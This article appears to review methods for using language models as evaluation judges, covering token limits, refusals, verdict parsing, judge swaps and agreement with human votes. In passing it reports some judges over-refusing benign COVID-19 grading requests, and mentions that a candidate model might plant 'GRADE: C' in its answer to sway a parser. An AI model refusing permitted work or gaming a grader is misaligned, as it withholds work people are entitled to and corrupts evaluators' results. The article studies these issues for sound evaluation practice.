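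Integrations usually limit the number of tokens in a reply, so a judge that gives its verdict at the end may be cut off before reaching it. In an early test by Ayyagari, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict, compared with almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The failed replies had exceeded the 4,096-token limit. Ayyagari suspects that Gemini got stuck repeating itself because the test allowed it only 128 tokens of internal reasoning, the minimum the model accepts. Someone who looked only at the failure rate might have rejected Gemini as a judge because of a setting that was easy to change.

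Token limits need particular care with reasoning models because the reasoning can count towards the limit. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all of them and accuracy was 8.4%. With reasoning off, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the same model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 52% to 93%. These tests used maths answers, but the same limits would cut off a judge's verdicts too. A limit that suits a default judge with one-line replies can therefore make a replacement that writes longer replies seem less accurate than it is.

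### Refusals and safety filters

A judge may also refuse to grade. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Claude judge refused to score two of six safety items, whatever the candidate had answered. The software averaged the other four, and the original report did not indicate that two scores were missing. Comparisons between candidates were still fair, since all of them lost the same two items. But a new judge that graded all six would average over a different set of items.

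Refusals can affect ordinary material as well. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 judges which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. Claude Sonnet refused 24.7% of the requests and gave malformed replies to another 22.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other 23 judges refused none. The paper counts refusals separately from malformed replies, which is useful because a better parser can recover a verdict from some malformed replies but not from a refusal.

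The integration can affect how often a judge returns no grade. One Gemini example in DeepEval's guide switches off the provider's adjustable safety filters so that they don't block grading. A later Gemini example, which uses Instructor, leaves the filters at their defaults. The same judge might therefore grade a harmful answer through the first integration and return nothing through the second.

### Extracting the verdict

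Inspect's parser takes the last grade in the reply because, as UK AISI explains, an earlier "GRADE: C" may come from the judge's reasoning, or from a candidate that wrote it into its answer to influence the result. This works if the judge follows the instruction to finish with its grade. If a judge gives its grade first and then adds that a different answer would have earned "GRADE: I", Inspect will record the wrong verdict. If a researcher tells the judge to write "PASS" or "FAIL" instead but doesn't change the search pattern, Inspect will find no grades.

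A parser can also misread a clear verdict. The first results in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) contained 190 verdicts of CORRECT and none of INCORRECT, which implied that a small model had answered every trivia question correctly. The researchers had read some of its wrong answers, so they knew this was impossible. Their parser had searched for "CORRECT" first, so it counted "INCORRECT", which contains that string, as "CORRECT". They fixed the parser and graded the saved answers again.

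Less obvious differences between parsers can matter nearly as much. Verma applied three plausible extraction rules to the same 1,319 maths answers and got accuracies of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The rule that gave 54.6% sometimes extracted a number from the middle of the working.

One alternative is to have a second model read the judge's reply. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each judge's free text into a list of verdicts, so changing the judge doesn't require rewriting the parser. The second model can also make mistakes, so it needs checking too.

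### Scoring items that have no verdict

Suppose a new judge grades 100 answers. It passes 60 and fails 20, and the parser can't read the other 20 replies. The score depends on what the framework does with those 20:

| Treatment of unreadable replies | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Count them as passes | 80 / 100 | 80% |

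If the old judge scored the same answers at 70% with no parse failures, the same replies from the new judge could make it look ten points stricter, five points more generous or ten points more generous, depending on how parse failures are counted.

Pipelines handle invalid verdicts and failed requests differently. Inspect excludes unreadable verdicts without asking the judge again. Microsoft's *Grader* describes a system for judging AI agents that reminds the judge up to twice if it submits an invalid grade. If requests to the judge keep failing, for example because of a rate limit, the system records a score of 0. The original runs in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) also scored network failures as 0, so an unreliable connection would have looked like wrong answers.

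Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in their experiment on debates between judges. Their code changed unreadable first-round verdicts to "A" without recording that it had done so. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points after debate, but they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They now ask researchers to report how often the parser succeeds and what rule they apply when it fails.

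Excluding unreadable verdicts is fair only if they are unrelated to answer quality. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) tested a drug-information system in two modes. Judges' verdicts were unreadable for 47–50% of answers in the mode that wrote prose with many claims, and for 30–35% in the other. Counting these verdicts as "No" instead of dropping them changed which mode scored higher.

Retries can also create differences between judges. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran some unreadable replies from Claude and Gemini but none from GPT-4.1. A judge that gets more attempts will have fewer missing verdicts, so the same retry rule should apply to every judge.

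When some parse failures remain, a researcher can report a range. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does this for the only one of its four judges that had parse failures, giving one figure that excludes the failures and another that assumes the worst about them. For the hypothetical judge above, the full range is 60% to 80%, which is too wide to show whether it is stricter than the old judge.

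### Settings in DeepEval's sample code

The examples in DeepEval's guide show how to connect a model, and people may copy them without noticing that some settings affect the grades.

The first example loads Llama-3 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which saves memory but makes them less precise. The example's label, "Llama-3 8B", omits the compression. The effect on grading is hard to predict. Verma found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B stayed within a point of the original on general knowledge and maths but solved five fewer of 164 coding problems, while a 4-bit Mistral-7B showed no loss.

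The same example turns on random sampling, so the model draws each token from its five most likely options. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, about three runs in ten will return "no". The example for Amazon's cloud service sets the temperature to 0.4, which also allows random variation. A temperature of 0 reduces this variation, but not every model accepts it. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the setting and ran at its default temperature, while the other 24 judges ran at 0. Inspect drops the setting, with a warning, when an OpenAI model is reasoning.

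The guide's first Mistral example limits replies to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. Some metrics ask for a verdict and a reason for each of several statements, so the JSON could be cut off and trigger DeepEval's invalid-JSON error. The example also loads the base version of Mistral 7B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions. A later example uses the instruction-trained version and replaces the 100-token limit with one of 2,500. That limit covers both the prompt and the reply, so the longer the answer being graded, the fewer tokens are left for the judge's reply.

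### Prompts written for another judge

Developers often test a grading prompt on the default judge and revise it until the verdicts look right. The prompt then compensates for that model's tendencies. If the default judge passes vague answers, the developer might add "be strict", and a replacement that is already strict could then fail acceptable answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the amount of detail in a prompt affects how lenient judges are.

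Judges also differ in how much small changes in a prompt's wording affect their verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge the same items under two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and repeated one instruction unchanged to measure ordinary variation. On factual statements, both Llama 3 8B and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict at least 99% of the time when the instruction was repeated. Rewording it lowered Llama's agreement with itself by 11.4 points and Gemini's by 1.6. The test measures consistency and can't show which wording produces better grades, but it does show that rewording a prompt may change a replacement judge's verdicts much more than the default judge's.

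The order of sample gradings in a prompt may have a similar effect. When Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five worked examples in five different orders, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. This result comes from one model answering questions rather than grading.

Updates to the framework may also change the prompt. According to UK AISI, Inspect's default grading prompts are now about 150 tokens longer than in earlier versions. If a researcher compares an old score from the default judge with a new score from another model, both the judge and the prompt may have changed. It is better to rerun the old judge, if it is still available, on the current version of Inspect, and to try the new judge with the same prompt before adapting the prompt.

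### An acceptance test for a new integration

Before a full evaluation, a researcher can run the old and new judges on a small set of saved answers, using the complete pipeline:

1. **Known answers.** Grade about 20 clearly good and 20 clearly bad answers, including an empty one and a bad one that contains the text "GRADE: C". Read the raw reply for every mistake to see whether the judge or the parser caused it.
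2. **Parse rate.** Count the replies that follow the format exactly and, separately, those that yield a valid verdict, as *PRIMEAPE* (2026) does. Ayyagari stopped a run if more than 1% of verdicts were unreadable.
3. **Refusals and cut-off replies.** Count each separately, using the stop reason that the provider returns. Include the most sensitive items in the benchmark.
4. **Swapped order.** For pairwise grading, run each comparison in both orders. If the verdict is "A" both times, the judge may be favouring a position or the parser may be falling back to "A".
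5. **Spread of verdicts.** Check that every verdict that should occur does occur. This would have exposed the parser that never found "INCORRECT".

Forty answers are enough to expose a badly broken integration but not an occasional fault. If none of 40 replies fails to parse, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 replies without a failure. The parse, refusal and cut-off checks don't need answers with known grades, so a researcher can easily run them on several hundred ordinary items.

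## Experiments that change only the judge

The most direct way to measure a judge's effect is to have several judges grade the same saved answers. Since the answers don't change, any difference in the results comes from the judge or the code around it. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale, and several benchmark papers did it on a smaller scale to check their own results.

### Ten judges on the same answers

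Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight gpt-oss 120b. For the exam questions, each judge compared 600 answers by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the verified answers from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers ran every judge with each of three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long one with 14 worked examples, at two levels of reasoning effort. Each of the resulting 60 setups graded all 600 answers.

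The setups were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst reached 92.7%. The judges differed much more in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passed a bad answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a leniency of 97.2%, and GPT-5.6 Terra had 41.1%.

It would be easy to mistake this for a 56-point difference in scores. In fact both judges made few errors, so the effect on the candidate's score is much smaller. Each judge gave 3,600 verdicts across its six setups, and the paper's error counts are enough to work out the effect:

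| Judge | Wrongful passes | Wrongful fails | Leniency | Effect on the candidate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 208 | 6 | 97.2% | +5.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 105 | 28 | 78.9% | +2.1 points |
| gpt-oss 120b | 32 | 42 | 43.2% | −0.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 93 | 41.1% | −0.8 points |

Replacing GPT-5.6 Terra with Gemini 3.7 Flash would raise the candidate's score by about 6.4 points. That could change the leaderboard ranking of systems with similar scores, but it is only about a ninth of the leniency gap.

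The accuracy figures need more caution because the reference labels came partly from the judges themselves. The dataset supplied the correct answer to each question, but not whether Gemini's answer matched it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the majority verdict as the label for the 553 of 600 items on which at least 90% of the 60 setups agreed, and labelled the other 47 by hand. Every judge therefore counts as correct by definition on the 429 items where all the setups agreed. Average accuracy on the 47 hand-labelled items was only 64.4%, but the judges disagreed most on those items, so this figure understates their accuracy on ordinary answers.

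The 90% rule can also count a judge's correct verdicts as errors. Each model accounts for six of the 60 setups. If one model detected a mistake in all six of its setups and the other nine models always missed it, agreement would be exactly 90%, and the six correct verdicts would count as errors. The 6.4-point difference between Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra doesn't depend on the labels, though, because relabelling an answer changes the judges' error counts but not how many answers each judge passed.

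Judges disagreed mostly on a small number of answers. When only the judge model changed, the verdict changed on 4.1% of all items but on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones. Judges will therefore look more interchangeable in an evaluation with mostly clear-cut answers than in one with many ambiguous answers.

The difference between two judges' scores also depends on the prompt they share. Average leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. The long prompt tells the judge to fail an answer with a critical error in its reasoning even if the final result matches, so some of the extra "errors" may come from judges following that instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra became much stricter, while Gemini 3.7 Flash barely changed. By the paper's error counts, the gap between their scores was 4.9 points with the shortest prompt and 7.8 with the longest. Lowering reasoning effort had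 far less effect, changing average accuracy by 0.1 points and average leniency by about two.

All the answers came from one candidate, so this test can't show whether changing the judge would change the ranking of several candidates. It also can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash grades every model leniently or only related models, a possibility that Vaugrante and Hagendorff raise.

Their other test used the sentences that people had rated for sentiment or toxicity. Ten judge models, three prompts and four rating scales made 120 setups for each quality. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, a setup's average rating differed from the human average by a mean of 0.11 points. Changing only the model typically moved this difference by 0.08 points for sentiment (at most 0.39) and 0.15 for toxicity (at most 0.53). Each model also tended to err in the same direction on both qualities, rating sentences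 either too high or too low.

For toxicity, the rating scale had a slightly larger average effect (0.19 points) than the model did, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variation. Most of the scale effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, probably because judges read zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Without that scale, the effect falls to 0.07 points.

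No judge was consistently closest to the human ratings. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models came first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. The judges agreed closely with one another, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Still, someone who picks a judge after testing one prompt and one scale may find that a different judge comes closest with another combination.

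### Replacing a judge with a larger or newer one

Researchers often change judges because a better model has come out, and they may assume that it will also grade better. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption for two kinds of upgrade, a larger model and a newer release. They used four Qwen3 models with between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and four successive versions of MiniMax's M2 model, from M2 to M2.7. They also ran two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for comparison.

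The judges graded items from four datasets that already had reference labels:

- **LLMBar:** 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges
- **PandaLM:** 894 pairs covering a broad range of tasks
- **Chatbot Arena:** 1,997 pairs on which users had voted
- **Judge's Verdict:** 200 answers to technical questions, marked on three levels

Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test to distinguish real gains from chance on the three sets of pairs. The test counts only the pairs that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Suppose the new judge alone is right on 50 pairs and the old judge alone on 30. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time, which would pass the usual 5% threshold in a single test. But the study ran 18 tests, and chance alone would make about one of them pass. The researchers therefore applied a correction that requires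 a probability below about 0.3% for the strongest result.

Only two results passed, both for the step from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion one. On LLMBar this raised accuracy from 46.3%, slightly worse than tossing a coin, to 61.7%. The other significant gain was on Chatbot Arena. Further increases in size brought smaller gains, and sometimes none:

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
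|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The largest Qwen3 judge has about 19 times as many parameters as the smallest but scored slightly lower on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict. Both differences are within the margin of error.

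None of the MiniMax upgrades changed accuracy on the pairs by more than 2.2 points, and none of the changes was significant even before the correction. The versions may still not be interchangeable, because a real gain of two points is hard to detect with 419 pairs, and judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Someone who moves from one MiniMax version to the next can expect similar accuracy, but some verdicts may change.

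The study didn't isolate why different judges led on different datasets. One likely reason is that the datasets test different skills. On LLMBar, a judge has to avoid favoring an answer that looks better than it is, while on Chatbot Arena it has to predict which answer a particular user preferred. Some of the leads may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for GLM-5.1's 68.0% on Judge's Verdict runs from 61.2% to 74.1%. Either way, a judge's accuracy on a public dataset is weak evidence of how it will grade a different kind of answer.

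### Judge swaps in benchmark papers

Some benchmark papers regrade part of their results with other judges. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how AI tutors respond to students who refuse to work, get upset or lose interest. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that take over one step of an unfinished research project. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can match a face, a voice or a description to the right person's profile and answer questions about that person.

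| Source | Default judge | Other judges | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TutorCaseBench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Lin and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.72, between the two other judges | 0.93–0.96 for the share of checklist items passed |
| Oh and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61–0.81, for GPT-5.6-sol | 0.89–0.91 for the overall score |

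In *TutorCaseBench*, the rubric for each student lists strategies that worked for that student in a published case study. The judge decides whether the tutor's response meets each criterion, and the response succeeds if it meets at least one. For the check, all three judges graded responses from 11 tutors on a quarter of the student profiles.

Two judges could put the top three of 11 tutors in exactly opposite orders, agree on the other eight, and still have a rank correlation of 0.96. The top three tutors in the main results were Claude Opus 4.7 (55.8%), GPT-5.5 (54.7%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (52.2%), which were also the three judges. The check supports the claim that these three are better tutors than the models at the bottom, but it can't establish which of the three is best.

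The appendix on the choice of judge doesn't report tutors' success rates under each judge, so readers can't tell whether one judge was stricter overall. This matters because one of the paper's main findings is that even the strongest tutor succeeds in only 55.8% of cases, and a stricter or more lenient judge could change that figure.

Lin and colleagues give enough detail to see how two judges differ. Their benchmark breaks each task into yes-or-no checklist items, about 16 per task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash both graded 9,874 of these items:

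| | Qwen passes | Qwen fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek passes | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek fails | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agreed on 8,043 passes and 1,116 fails, or 92.8% of the items. DeepSeek passed 82.1% of items and Qwen 88.0%, so they would often have agreed by chance:

$$p_e = 0.821 \times 0.880 + 0.179 \times 0.120 \approx 0.744$$

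$$\kappa = \frac{0.928 - 0.744}{1 - 0.744} \approx 0.72$$

A kappa of 0.72 is usually considered good, but it doesn't show that the disagreements ran mostly one way. In 648 of the 715 disagreements (91%), DeepSeek marked the item as failed and Qwen marked it as passed, so Qwen's overall pass rate was 5.9 points higher. In the benchmark's main results, models ranked next to each other differ by at most 5.7 points in the average share of items passed. If one paper graded a model with Qwen and another graded its neighbour with DeepSeek, the difference between the judges could be larger than the difference between the models.

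The judges also agreed much less about failures than about passes. Of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek failed, Qwen passed 37%. That figure is more useful than the 92.8% to someone looking for an agent's mistakes. Lin and colleagues don't yet have human labels for these items, so they can't tell whether DeepSeek is too strict, Qwen is too lenient, or both.

The benchmark's main score is more sensitive to such differences, because an agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every item. The best agent, GPT-6.1-Sol, missed only one or two items in 47 of its 76 failed runs, so one or two changed verdicts could turn any of those runs into a success. On 20 tasks graded by DeepSeek, Qwen and the default judge, the average rank correlation between judges was 0.95 for the share of items passed and 0.90 for the main score. For comparison, in a ranking of seven agents with no ties, swapping one pair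 of adjacent agents gives a correlation of 0.96, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.93. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest share of items passed under all three judges.

The overall rank correlations in Oh and colleagues' paper include many items that no judge graded. About half of the benchmark's 750 questions have no answer in the supplied profiles, and the correct response is to say so. A program scores these by searching for phrases such as "I can't decide", so their scores stay the same whichever judge grades the rest. On the 391 questions that a judge graded, the rank correlation with the default judge was only 0.66 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6-sol also gave most models lower scores.

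Oh and colleagues conclude that their overall ranking is "reasonably robust" to the choice of judge, and the same model came first under both of the other judges. Their conclusion is fair for the overall score, but the order is likely to change with the judge if models are ranked on how well they answer questions rather than on how well they balance answering and abstaining.

### Safety evaluations

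A safety evaluation often reports how frequently a model helped with harmful requests. According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff, Beyer and colleagues showed in 2025 that choosing judges inconsistently is enough to make the results of different safety papers incomparable.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 70, gives usable instructions for 10 and gives vague or incomplete help for the other 20. The harm rate is 10% if the judge counts only usable instructions as harmful, and 30% if it counts any help. If one paper tests a safeguard with the narrower definition and another tests a rival safeguard with the broader one, the first safeguard may look three times as effective even if the models' answers are identical.

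When Vaugrante and Hagendorff changed only the model, the average rating on a seven-point scale moved by more than 0.2 points in 29% of comparisons for toxicity, compared with 5% for sentiment. The toxicity result gives some idea of how much judges differ on sensitive material, although rating how offensive a sentence is differs from deciding whether an answer would help someone cause harm. If an evaluation counts every answer above some cut-off as harmful, the effect of a 0.2-point shift on its result depends on how many answers are close to that cut-off.

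Clearer instructions brought the judges' average toxicity ratings closer to the human average. The gap was 0.21 points with the shortest prompt and 0.12 with the longest, which described every level of the scale and gave examples. A safety evaluation should likewise depend less on the choice of judge if its instructions say whether partial help counts as harm.

### Why benchmark checks tend to look reassuring

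All three benchmark papers found that their rankings mostly survived a change of judge. There are several reasons to expect less stability elsewhere.

These benchmarks have detailed rubrics, which leave judges less to disagree about than a bare scale from 1 to 10. In ARE-bench, each checklist item covers one requirement and comes with a rule for passing it and the evidence the judge must find, which settles many decisions the judge would otherwise make. Detail alone isn't enough, though, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt widened the gap between GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash. That prompt added general principles about what makes an answer correct, whereas a checklist states what the answer to a particular task must contain.

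The candidates in these papers also differ widely in quality. In *TutorCaseBench*, 24 points separate the best tutor from the worst, so a judge would have to favour some tutors very strongly to reverse the whole ranking. Developers usually face harder comparisons, such as between two versions of the same product that differ by a point or two. A high rank correlation across very different models is little evidence that judges would agree on such close comparisons.

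The replacement judges were mostly strong, recent models too. Replacing a commercial judge with a small model on a laptop is a much bigger change. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found an accuracy gap of almost 44 points between GLM-5.1 and the smallest Qwen3 model. None of the three benchmark papers tested a replacement that small.

With only 7 or 11 systems, the rank correlations are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.66 across 11 models has a rough 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.9. *TutorCaseBench* and Oh et al. both report statistically significant correlations, but this is only evidence against a true correlation of zero, which few people would expect from two competent judges. It would be more useful to test whether the judges agree on the comparisons that support each paper's conclusions.

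Finally, authors decide which checks to run and which results to emphasize. Lin and colleagues plot the rankings for the share of items passed rather than for their main score because, they explain, its correlation was higher. They report both figures, as Oh and colleagues do for their overall score and the judged questions, so readers can see the weaker result. Other authors may be less open. If a check overturned their paper's ranking, they might well change the judge or the rubric before publishing, and readers would see only the version that passed. There is no sign that this happened in these three papers, but such changes would make published checks look better than the average unpublished one.

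Even a stable ranking could be wrong if the judges share a bias, so comparisons with people matter. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) looked at how often researchers make them. They used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 about generating text. The share of these papers using a language model as judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it overtook human evaluation (43%). Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly compared a judge with human evaluation.

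The figure for the whole period was below 8%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this as a share of the studies that used a judge, but it appears to be a share of all the papers, including those from years when hardly anyone used one. If the 16% is also a share of all papers, about a third of the 2025 papers that used a judge checked it against people. These counts are approximate. Researchers who read 90 of the papers agreed with the language model 88.9% of the time on whether a paper contained such a check.

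A comparison with people also covers only the judge that the researchers tested, not one that someone substitutes later.

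## Judges compared with human votes on the same answers

When two judges disagree about which of two systems is better, and people have voted on the same answers, a researcher can check which judge's conclusion matches the human votes. Han and Kim did this with contests from Chatbot Arena.

The votes come from a public dataset collected between April and July 2025 by LMArena, which runs the site. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, users wrote in more than 100 languages, and roughly a quarter of the recent requests were about coding. Users could vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad.

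### The design of the study

Han and Kim kept contests with a single request and a clear winner. They chose nine systems, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of the 36 possible pairs, 33 had enough votes to include. The main sample had 4,000 contests.

Five judges from three providers graded every contest: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Each judge saw the two answers in both orders. If it picked the same system both times, that system won. Any other combination counted as a tie.

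The study was preregistered, which means that the researchers fixed their hypotheses, sample, prompt and analysis code before they requested the verdicts. They had four hypotheses:

- Judges would often disagree with voters on single contests (median kappa below 0.6) but would rank the systems much as voters did (median Kendall's tau above 0.8).
- A conclusion that judges from two providers both reached would match the voters' conclusion more often than one judge's conclusion would.
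- To get a stable result for a pair of systems, a judge would typically need at most twice as many verdicts as the number of human votes required.
- Judges would disagree with the voter on the same contests more often than independent errors would produce.

After registration, Han and Kim dropped a sixth judge, an open-weight model, because using it would have required another hosting account. They also changed how a majority vote treats ties. They disclose that they had already seen the Claude judges' results when they made both decisions. The change to the majority vote affects none of the hypotheses. Dropping the sixth judge matters more, because the test of agreement between providers now uses three pairs of judges instead of six.

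### How well the rankings matched

The median kappa was 0.22. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, when a typical judge picked a winner, it chose the same answer as the voter about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judges also returned ties in 12% to 22% of contests, which lowers the kappa further because the sample contains no tied votes and every tie therefore counts as a disagreement.

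The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 that the hypothesis required. Each pair that a judge orders differently from the voters lowers tau by 1/18, so $d$ such pairs give

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{d}{18}$$

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 6 |
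| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 15 |

Two unrelated rankings of nine systems would differ on the order of 18 pairs on average, so Luna's ranking was little closer to the voters' than a random one. The hypothesis therefore failed as a general rule, but it fits Flash-Lite and Haiku well, since both often disagreed with individual votes and still put nearly all the systems in the voters' order.

This is possible because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose voters prefer system A to system B in 80% of contests, and a judge reverses 30% of the voters' verdicts at random. The judge will then prefer A in 62% of contests (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so A still wins, but by a smaller margin. If the same number of errors all favour B, A wins only 50% of contests, and a few more errors would put B ahead.

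It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, simulated judges that each matched human choices in exactly 60% of comparisons. Some erred evenly across all pairs, and others mainly on pairs far apart in quality. The latter produced much worse rankings, even though they did better on close pairs. Brocai and Becker then had six real judges rank school texts and student essays, showing each pair in both orders. Consistency on pairs far apart in quality had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.56 (not statistically significant) for consistency over all pairs.

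Tau alone can't show whether the judges in the Arena study erred at random, because all five, even Luna, had a tau within the range that random errors at the same rate would produce. The systems each judge favoured are better evidence.

### Which providers' systems each judge favoured

Han and Kim compared the average score a judge gave each provider's systems with the average score from voters, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than voters did, which is about one extra win in every four contests. Voters ranked the three Claude systems lowest of the nine. Those three form 18 pairs with the other six systems, so moving them up can reverse many pairs at once, which probably accounts for most of the 15 pairs that Luna ordered differently from voters.

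Opus and Sonnet also scored Anthropic's systems higher than voters did, by 0.10 and 0.07 respectively. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. All five judges scored the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did.

Han and Kim also measure how much more a judge favours its own provider than it favours the others. The figure is +0.19 for Flash-Lite, +0.17 for Opus, +0.13 for Sonnet, −0.04 for Luna and −0.14 for Haiku. Luna's figure is within the margin of error of zero.

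Flash-Lite's figure may not be a sign of favouritism towards Google, although it looks like one. Voters put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places, and Flash-Lite scored both providers' systems higher than voters did and everyone else's lower. Haiku, an Anthropic model, did almost the same. Both judges exaggerated the differences voters saw between systems, which does not harm a ranking.

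Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, call this tendency decisiveness. When people preferred the stronger of two systems in about 80% of contests, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. Gera and colleagues correct for decisiveness before they measure a judge's bias towards particular systems. Han and Kim don't make this correction, so some of Flash-Lite's preference for Google may be a more consistent preference for strong systems. Decisiveness can't explain why Opus and Sonnet favour Anthropic, because voters ranked Anthropic's systems last.

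### Repeating a conclusion with another provider's judge

Researchers without human labels sometimes check a result by repeating it with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this check with the three low-cost judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, on the 23 pairs of systems for which the human preference was statistically significant. Precision is the share of a judge's significant conclusions that match the voters', and coverage is the share of the 23 pairs for which there is a conclusion.

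| Judge or pair of judges | Conclusions that match the voters' | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |

Average precision rose from 0.80 for single judges to 0.90 for pairs, which supports the hypothesis. But all of the gain came from pairing Luna with another judge. Half of Luna's conclusions were wrong, and requiring Haiku or Flash-Lite to agree removed six of those seven errors. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite did not raise precision, because both reached the same 22 correct conclusions and the same wrong one.

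Someone who started with Haiku and used Luna as the check would have been worse off. They would have discarded 15 of Haiku's 23 conclusions, all of them correct, and kept the one wrong conclusion because Luna made the same mistake.

Agreement on a single conclusion looks the same whether it is between Haiku and Flash-Lite or between Haiku and Luna. Repeating many comparisons gives a little more information, since Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and Haiku and Luna agreed on only eight. Such a low rate is a sign that at least one judge disagrees with people, but finding out which one requires human labels.

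### Collecting more verdicts

To find how many verdicts a judge needs, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 contests for each pair of systems. They looked for the smallest sample size at which the judge favoured the voters' overall choice in at least 95% of samples. The table covers the 23 pairs in which one system had a human win rate of at least 60%.

| Source | 25 contests | 50 contests | 100 contests | Not reached |
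|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Finding the winner took fewer verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite than votes from humans. This fits their decisiveness, because a judge that exaggerates a real difference finds the winner sooner. A sample of 25 contests will favour a system that wins 60% of the time in about 85% of cases, and one that wins 70% of the time in about 98%.

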